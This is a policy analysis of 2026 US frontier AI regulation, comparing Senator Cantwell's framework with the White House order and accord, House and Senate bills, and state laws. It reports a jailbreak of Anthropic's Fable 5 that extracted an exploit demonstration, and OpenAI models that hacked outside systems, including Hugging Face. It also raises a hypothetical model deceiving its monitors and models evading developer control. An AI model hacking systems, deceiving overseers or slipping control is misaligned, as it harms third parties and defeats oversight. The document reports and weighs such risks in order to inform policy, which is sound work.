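The additional subjects could attract supporters who care little about frontier models. Rounds already supports defensive AI, which offers help to towns and hospitals without itself restricting any developer's model. Child safety could matter more. Children's advocates, along with artists and state lawmakers, helped stop two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*. Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026) shows that overriding those laws remained a White House priority. It was also part of the Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anyone who wants to override state laws therefore has a reason to offer children's advocates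 something, which gives Cantwell's fifth principle some value in negotiations.

The wider scope may also help her keep her party together. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from the office of Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, begins with workers and children, and none of its six headings is about catastrophic risk. Senators with those priorities might not put much effort into a bill that dealt only with pathogens and escaping AI agents.

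But each subject also brings opponents and delay. Banks, employers and insurers, which have little reason to fight over how OpenAI tests a model, have a strong reason to fight a rule on how they use software to judge people. Other Senate committees would also want a say, since worker training belongs largely to the committee on health, education and labour, bank lending to the Banking Committee, and treaties to the Foreign Relations Committee. This Congress had about three months left when Cantwell published the framework.

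A single bill containing all six principles would therefore probably be harder to pass than one on frontier models alone, mostly because it would also cover consequential decisions. The protections for children seem more likely to gain votes than to lose them. The defensive AI provisions might well pass on their own, and a Republican who had joined Cantwell to get them would then have less reason to accept the audits.

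## The case for voluntary commitments

The White House wants to test frontier models by agreement with their developers, who would also bring in their own auditors. According to *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), its fact sheet on the executive order Trump signed in June, government should "partner with innovators" and ensure that "the best and safest tech is deployed rapidly".

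A voluntary agreement can take effect within weeks. The June order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a process for reviewing frontier models, and they met the deadline. Cantwell's audits could not begin until Congress passed a bill, NIST wrote standards and enough auditors learned to apply them, which could take years. Developers would release many new models in that time.

An agreement is also easier to change than a statute. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in a House task force's report on the technology, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That report was less than two years old. If Congress had written a particular safety test into law when it came out, developers might now be spending money on a test that every model passes. Cantwell would address this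 by having NIST update the standards as risks change, while Congress would fix only the duty to meet them. But NIST would still have to consult on each revision and publish it, which is slower than revising an agreement with six companies.

Voluntary testing can also draw on government expertise. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems, knows more about hacking than most private auditors. It can test a model using methods too secret to publish, so developers can't train the model to pass. A company may also tell a partner things that it would hide from a regulator with the power to fine it. Congress could give the NSA a role in mandatory tests too, so only the argument about candour specifically favours a voluntary system.

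David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, also worries that licensing would lead to "regulatory capture" by the biggest laboratories, which would bend the rules in their own favour. Unlike a start-up, Google can afford a department to deal with licence applications. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Sacks got the administration to keep licensing out of the June order.

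### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after he refused to sign a fuller draft. The lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had reportedly raised concerns about that draft, and calls the voluntary version a "workable starting point".

Much of the order consists of binding instructions to federal agencies. The agencies had 30 days to start strengthening the government's cyber defences, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. These instructions resemble Cantwell's fourth principle.

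Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers frontier models, and a developer can decline any part of it. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. A power company, for example, might use the model to find weaknesses in its systems before attackers do. Nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

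The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the order. CAISI's separate agreements might still cover such a model. Cantwell's standards would have to address both dangers.

Early access under Trump's executive order may help agencies learn, before a model's release, how it could be abused, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury, which leads work on the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that companies could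 still release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted that it sets up a system for reviewing models before release.

### The June interventions

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used compulsion. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cyber work. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that got it to identify software flaws and in one case to show how to exploit one.

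An administration official told Axios that the government first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter requiring a licence before anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, could use either model. Violations would bring penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

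Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and only of a narrow jailbreak. Its later tests support the complaint, since every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic was testing its own product, but the tests are specific enough for outsiders to repeat. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

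Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests from programmers. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick described the work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

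OpenAI's case was milder. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed and first released the model to about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer.

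OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The general release followed on 9 July, after technical testing and talks with the White House. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

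The order to Anthropic was not voluntary. OpenAI received a request rather than a legal order, but it came about two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, and OpenAI had good reason to expect a similar order if it refused. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). Sacks also objected, warning on X that the country would depart from a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

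GPT-5.6 is still the White House's best example of voluntary commitments working. The government tested the model, the developer changed it, and the public got it about two weeks later. A statutory audit might well have taken longer. But the administration had a threat available at the time, so the case is weak evidence of what companies would do if they could refuse without consequences.

The Fable dispute partly supports the argument about immature methods. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. It proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily someone can find them. If a law had passed in May, it could have fixed a worse measure in place. But without any published measure, the government shut down a product with hundreds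 of millions of users over a demonstration that weaker models could match. Anthropic concluded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where "super intelligence" just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

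The companies promised four layers of control, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). First, they will monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that it does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, a separate internal team will check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board will receive reports from all three and oversee the fixes. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

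The first layer has an advantage over an audit timed for release because it applies while a model is still in training. The external check is weaker than it sounds, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what it intends. If the company intends to review one conversation in a thousand and does so, the control is operating as intended, no matter how many attacks it misses.

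The accord provides no penalty for a broken promise, and Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but skipping a promised audit is not in itself a crime. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public and would be the natural agency to pursue a false promise about safety.

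Compared with Cantwell's requirements, the promises leave most decisions to the company:

| | Joint Commitment | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding if Congress enacts it |
| Standard | The company's own controls, with best practices agreed among companies | Federal standards written by NIST |
| Outside check | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls | Independent audits against the federal standards, with continuous testing |
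| Release | No promise to wait for the auditor | A covered model must pass an audit first |
| Reporting | To a committee of the company's board | Public disclosure of risks, and mandatory incident reports |
| Breach | No stated penalty | Consequences, possibly civil or criminal penalties |

The accord's supporters differ on whether it is enough. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, while Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Zuckerberg also told reporters it was a start. Two weeks later the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, in which Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

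### Secrecy, incumbents and broken promises

By 1 August, the agencies had finished the White House review framework, which sets out how the government examines models under the June order. The administration then showed it to selected companies. Most smaller and open-source developers were not among them, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort.

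Their complaint uses Sacks's argument about regulatory capture against the administration. A large laboratory that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a start-up has to guess. Customers the government accepts as trusted partners also gain, because they get the strongest models before their competitors. Supporters can reply that few small developers build models good enough at hacking to qualify, and that a published benchmark would help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the test secret, but it doesn't explain why a developer can't read how to apply, how long a review takes or how to challenge a decision.

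Some of these problems can be fixed without making the reviews mandatory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra check would take time and money, but the final decision would stay with agencies cleared to see the evidence.

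The lack of a penalty is harder to fix. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises, or found ways around them, in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding standards, so it has an interest in reaching that conclusion. More awkwardly for the companies, The New York Times reported on the day they signed the accord that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu notes. Managers can overrule an internal team that finds a problem. Reporting to an independent board committee might help, if the warnings reach it intact.

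The companies do face other pressure, since customers can leave and people harmed by a model can sue. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and a warning in Anthropic's prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Anthropic and OpenAI have also gone beyond the accord by promising outside evaluators access inside the company. But lawsuits mostly follow harm, and a company that is falling behind its competitors may decide to risk being sued. Export controls are a poor substitute for a penalty because they restrict foreigners' access. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign.

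### Cruz's "independent judges"

Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chair, demanded a single federal standard and said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, Roll Call reported on 7 October. Using such judges could be stricter than the accord.

How far this departs from self-regulation depends on who appoints the judges and what happens when they find against a company. If each developer picks its own judges and they report to its board, Cruz is describing the accord's third and fourth layers. If the government approves the judges and an unfavourable judgment keeps a model off the market, his proposal is close to Cantwell's audits. In a middle version, the judges would publish their findings but leave the release decision to the developer. That would put more pressure on companies than a confidential report to directors, without creating a licensing requirement.

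The phrase is too brief to show which of these Cruz wants, but it suggests he accepts that a company should not be the only judge of its own safety.

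## Competing bills in Congress

By 7 October, members of both parties had been working for months on bills that would bind frontier developers. One House bill had a full text. In the Senate, Cruz was helping to negotiate another bill, which was unpublished and had stalled a week earlier. Cantwell published her principles alone, without a Republican partner.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began with the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that combined safety rules for frontier models with provisions overriding many state AI laws. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed, in a text dated 22 July. It sorts developers into three groups by computing power, revenue and spending. The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer has all those in the table.

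| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report serious failures |
| Large frontier | Also took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
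| Very large frontier | Took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to keep judging whether its safeguards are adequate |

A developer can work out in advance whether these thresholds apply to it, which is harder with Cantwell's phrase about systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". But the computing threshold may become outdated. The official in charge could raise it but not lower it, even though the bill tells the official to take gains in training efficiency into account. As training methods keep getting more efficient, a model trained in 2028 might be more dangerous than any model of 2026 and still fall below the threshold.

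The bill defines catastrophic risk as the threat of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also play a particular part in the incident, such as giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of the damage threshold, since by Amodei's account the damage was minimal. OpenAI would probably have had to report it anyway, because the bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, however little damage it does. Developers would have to report such an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

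Large developers would have to write safety plans explaining which capabilities they treat as dangerous, how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally, and how they protect it from theft. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these plans within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its plan. This approach has some of the weakness of the White House accord, because a company can fully comply with a lax plan. However, the government's minimum would limit how lax the plan could be, and breaking it could lead to a fine.

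For very large developers, the licensed organisation would also assess whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This is a difficult judgement for a technical assessor. For example, a model might speed up the search for new antibiotics but have a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic. One competent, honest assessor could put that chance at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, and they could reach opposite conclusions. Cantwell's measurable standards would spare auditors this judgement, if NIST managed to write them.

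The FRONTIER Act would let a developer choose and pay its assessor, an arrangement that usually encourages leniency. The bill tries to counter this through licensing. To get a licence, an assessor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. An assessor would therefore risk its whole business by being lenient with one client. However, people harmed by a model could rarely sue the assessor, because the bill grants it immunity except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

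The assessor would report at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time, and would cover models that the company uses only internally, which an audit timed for release would miss. But more than 18 months could pass between the bill becoming law and a developer hiring an assessor. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and would then need time to license an assessor, and developers would have up to a year after that to hire one.

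The US attorney general would enforce most of these duties, with fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. State attorneys general could also sue if they had signed up to receive the developers' reports. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

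This power might appeal even to the companies, given Lutnick's unpublished order to Anthropic in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, a commerce secretary who issued a final order would have to give the facts and reasons in writing and state what the developer must do or show for the order to end.

Unlike Cantwell's framework, the House bill puts the new under secretary, not NIST, in charge of the rules, and it schedules assessments by calendar without delaying a model's release. An unfavourable assessment leads to recommended corrections, a published summary and, if the danger is imminent, a possible emergency order. A model that might help a terrorist two years from now would be hard to describe as an imminent danger. However, Obernolte and Trahan have settled much that Cantwell left open, including which developers are covered and the penalties for violations.

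### The Senate draft

Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, led the Senate talks. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The senators published no text, and most of what is known about the draft comes from anonymous aides and a lobbyist, who spoke to Reuters while the terms were still under negotiation.

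The draft would have given AI developers a duty of care, which in ordinary law is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming other people. For example, a shopkeeper who leaves a wet floor unmarked may have to pay a customer who slips on it. According to Stan, developers would have had to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported on 15 September that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. The secretary could then act before anyone was hurt, whereas courts normally hear duty-of-care cases after the harm has occurred.

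Under a duty of care, Congress would not have to decide in 2026 which tests a developer should run in 2030, because what counts as "reasonable" would change with the technology. But a developer might learn what was reasonable only when the secretary or a judge disagreed with it. Another risk is that "reasonable" could come to mean whatever the leading companies already do, although courts have sometimes refused to accept that. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios, even though few tugs carried them at the time. Standards from NIST would give developers clearer instructions, and Congress could combine them with a duty of care by treating compliance as evidence of reasonable precautions.

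The Senate draft would also have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. This power was closer to Cantwell's position than the House bill's emergency orders are, because the reported terms did not limit it to imminent dangers. But if the government did nothing, a company could release its model under the Senate draft, whereas Cantwell's framework would require it to wait for an audit. A shortage of auditors would therefore delay safe models along with dangerous ones under her framework, while a shortage of government testers under the Senate draft would allow some dangerous models to be released.

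Finally, the draft would have overridden state AI laws, which Cruz wanted from any federal standard.

### Why the talks stalled

The momentum did not last long. On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far to go, though their bill was still the most likely to produce action that year. According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz's interest in "independent judges" may mean he preferred testers from outside the government.

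The senators also had little time. Cruz had cancelled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. By 16 September the chance to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were competing for the remaining time. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill.

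Trump was a further obstacle. He still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day. A Republican senator who agreed to a strict bill therefore risked a quarrel with the president and, quite possibly, a veto. Ten days later, lawmakers still agreed on little about what to do, according to Nix's *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (2026).

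On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the election. Cruz explained that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. Trump signed the voluntary accord with the companies the same day. The accord probably made a law seem less urgent to Republicans who had doubts about one.

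On 7 October, Roll Call described Thune as preparing an AI bill without Cantwell. It was probably the same bill, since he was one of the three senators leading the talks. It is unusual for the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee to have no part in a bill that the committee's chair is helping to write, and her absence may help explain why she published her own principles. She had no draft to amend, and the talks had just failed over who tests the models, a question on which she had a definite view.

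### The hazard scale

Another plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), appeared in November without a named author. It proposes that the United States treat AI as it treats nuclear materials and dangerous germs, with a common scale of hazards and required safeguards for each level. American laboratories already work this way. A harmless strain of yeast needs little more than clean benches, while scientists who study Ebola work behind airlocks in sealed suits.

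NIST would set the AI levels together with the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

Cantwell could adopt this idea without changing her principles. Her framework already calls for "proportionate safeguards" from NIST, Roll Call reported, with closer review of systems that show dangerous capabilities or could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. A hazard scale is one way to decide what is proportionate. But the comparison with nuclear material makes the task sound easier than it is. Six months looks optimistic because a model's abilities are harder to measure than the amount of plutonium in a building, and they can grow when someone connects the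 model to a new tool or finds a better way to prompt it.

The two plans differ more over who does the checking. The November document would place teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, to review safeguards while a model is being built. Amodei had made a similar comparison with bank supervisors in September, but his evaluators would come from outside organisations. A developer couldn't replace a federal examiner it found too strict. But the government would have to hire examiners from the same small pool of experts as the companies, which pay far more.

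*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is less complete on penalties. It would make companies liable for harm caused by knowingly concealing serious risks or recklessly disregarding warning signs, but this passage is in a part on AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions, where models would also need independent testing before deployment. It is unclear what an examiner could do if a company that sold only to the public ignored the examiner's findings. Cantwell wants consequences for violations by any frontier developer. Her framework is also much broader, since the November plan would strictly limit examiners to national security and has no counterpart to her principles on children and workers.

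### Prospects after the midterms

In the six weeks after 7 October, Cantwell pursued parts of her framework through the two letters with Mike Rounds, which were the clearest sign of Republican interest in the framework. She had little reason to hurry to introduce a bill that would lapse in January.

The election considerably improved Cantwell's position. Democrats won the Senate on 3 November, as PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported, and also won the House. On 3 December, the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026) put the new majority at 56 seats.

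Cruz will therefore lose the Commerce Committee's chair in January 2027. Cantwell is the obvious successor, as the committee's senior Democrat and its former chair, and her seat was not up for election, but she has not been appointed. OPB's *6 PNW lawmakers could gain powerful positions as Democrats flip Congress* (2026) reported on 4 November that it was unclear who would inherit which role, and Schumer's December list covered the party's leadership posts, not the committee chairs.

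As chair, Cantwell could schedule a markup of her own bill without first agreeing with Cruz on who tests the models. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, she would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes on the Senate floor, and 11 Republicans plus two-thirds of the House to override a veto. OPB noted that Trump's veto power could make it hard for Democrats to pass significant laws. Cantwell may be able to win four Republican votes, given Rounds's letters and the earlier bills she wrote with Young and Blackburn. Persuading 11 Republicans to vote against a president of their own party would be far harder, so any AI safety law in the next two years will probably have to be one Trump is willing to sign.

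A committee chair can also open investigations, which require neither 60 votes nor the president's signature. The law firm K&L Gates predicts more investigations under the Democrats in *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Cantwell could, for example, call executives to testify about the incidents that she and Rounds described in October.

Other members were preparing their own proposals by December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran were launching a House caucus on AI safety. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wanted a joint House and Senate committee modelled on the one Congress formed in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Such a committee might take over some of the Commerce Committee's work on AI and so reduce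 Cantwell's influence. Bernie Sanders was still calling for a pause in advanced AI, which goes well beyond anything in her framework.

Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac survey in which 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. This does not help much in choosing between these plans, because someone who likes the White House accord could give the same answer as someone who wants a pause. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, doubted that Congress would act against an industry that pays for its members' campaigns.

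Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance and a former senior lawyer at Walmart, was more hopeful. She told the magazine that there seemed to be bipartisan support for safety requirements, possibly including mandatory independent testing and reports on companies' safety plans and incidents. Such a law would be closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Cantwell's framework, because it could require developers to have their models tested without making release depend on the results.

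## The Cato Institute's critique and the question of state laws

The libertarian Cato Institute responded to Cantwell's framework within two days with a mixed review, Juan Londoño's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026). Londoño accepted that a federal AI framework could help both consumers and industry, but only if Congress makes it "a unifying, preemptive statute". He thinks the country's experience with other digital technologies has already shown that a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

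Although it is libertarian, the Cato Institute wants a federal AI law, partly because some states have passed their own, so frontier developers will face regulation whether or not Congress acts. The other reason is what the Trump administration did to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, which Londoño had criticised before Cantwell published her framework.

### Approval before release

Much of Londoño's *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (17 July 2026) applies to Cantwell's proposal that a model should pass an audit before release, although the paper is not about her. He compares government vetting of AI models with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. He expects an equivalent for AI to lead to politicisation, regulatory capture and legal uncertainty.

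Londoño argues that the FDA can order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons, and that an AI regulator would probably punish companies the government disliked. He sees a particular risk of retaliation because people can use AI to create expressive content.

Cantwell's framework would leave officials less room for this, at least on paper, because auditors would apply measurable standards. If a standard let a model give useful help in at most 5 of 1,000 attempts to obtain instructions for a nerve agent, a company that had annoyed the president but whose model helped in only 3 could publish the result and challenge anyone who blocked the model's release. But NIST answers to the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire. A hostile secretary could press NIST to tighten the standard just before that company's release. Congress could make this harder by requiring public notice before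 any change.

The worry about speech is a weaker objection to the audits than to other parts of the framework. A test of whether a model gives instructions for making nerve agents doesn't assess its answers about immigration. Rules on what a chatbot may say to a child, which could follow from Cantwell's fifth principle, would regulate speech much more directly.

Capture is harder to rule out. The largest developers employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, so NIST would need their help to write the standards, and these developers could favour tests that suit their own products. Audits could also burden start-ups more than Google, as licensing would, but Cantwell can reply that her standards are for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, which few start-ups build. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, she also wants specialised standards for open-source models,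 which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. These standards would have to reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse and give developers clear guidance, so that the United States can lead in open-source AI. Those two aims will sometimes conflict. A developer can't recall an open-source model after thousands of people have copied it, so there is more reason to be strict before its release than before the release of a model that stays on the developer's computers.

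Londoño's July article partly supports Cantwell on legal uncertainty. He calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed", but he thinks the White House's informal process may be worse. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and Congress oversees it. In June, by contrast, nobody knew what made Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release or what would make either safe enough, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted. Londoño calls this "a licensing system in disguise". He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits the regulators' power.

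If Congress enacted Cantwell's framework, Londoño would get the statute and published standards he wants, and much of the focus on significant risks. To meet his other demands, a bill would need firm limits on the regulators, such as a deadline for each audit and a right to appeal to a court. He would presumably still oppose requiring approval before release. But he and Cantwell agree that Congress should set the rules, which the administration's position in June would not have allowed.

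### Whether the framework would override state laws

Cantwell left preemption out of her six principles, so she has neither accepted nor rejected Londoño's main condition.

If she wrote a bill that also didn't address whether it overrides state laws, most state AI laws would probably survive. Unless Congress explicitly overrides a state law, courts set it aside only if nobody can obey both it and the federal law, it obstructs the federal law's purpose, or Congress has regulated the field so thoroughly that states have no room to add rules. A developer could normally pass a federal audit and also publish the safety plan that California requires.

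Congress can state explicitly whether its own rule is a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may require employers to pay more. For medical devices, federal law sets something closer to a ceiling, since states may not add safety requirements that differ from the federal ones. Applying that rule in 2008, the Supreme Court held that a patient injured when a catheter burst during heart surgery could not sue the maker for negligence under state law, because the FDA had approved the device before it went on sale. AI companies would have good reason to ask Congress for similar protection for any model that passed an audit.

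Cantwell's record suggests how she might approach this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, an effort she helped lead. The ban would have removed state rules without putting a federal safety standard in their place. Yet in March 2026, AI & Tech Brief reported that she had met Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to discuss the administration's plan for a uniform national standard. She seems willing to discuss overriding state laws if the federal replacement is good enough. She may also have left the subject out of her framework to avoid a dispute within her party, since House Democratic leaders were very sceptical of the White House's plan.

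### State frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. All three laws cover transparency, companies' safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California was first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which became law in September 2025. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and takes in more than $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

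New York passed its law, the RAISE Act, later in 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's. It is due to take effect in January 2027, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed with SB 315.

A company covered by both the California and New York laws might find that one of its models has been deceiving the staff who monitor it, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York would require a report within three days. California would allow 15 days, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Without such a danger, the company could meet both deadlines by reporting to each state within three days. It would have to deal with two offices, two forms and perhaps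 two sets of lawyers, so the laws duplicate work but don't contradict each other.

A contradiction between state laws would be more serious. If one state required a company to publish the details of a dangerous capability and another required it to keep them secret, the company could not obey both, even with more staff. The three states' laws are similar enough to make this unlikely for now, but more states may pass their own.

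States have also considered much stricter rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the more modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, became law, while the most demanding failed. For example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a 2024 bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. By CSIS's account, no state law has gone as far as Cantwell would.

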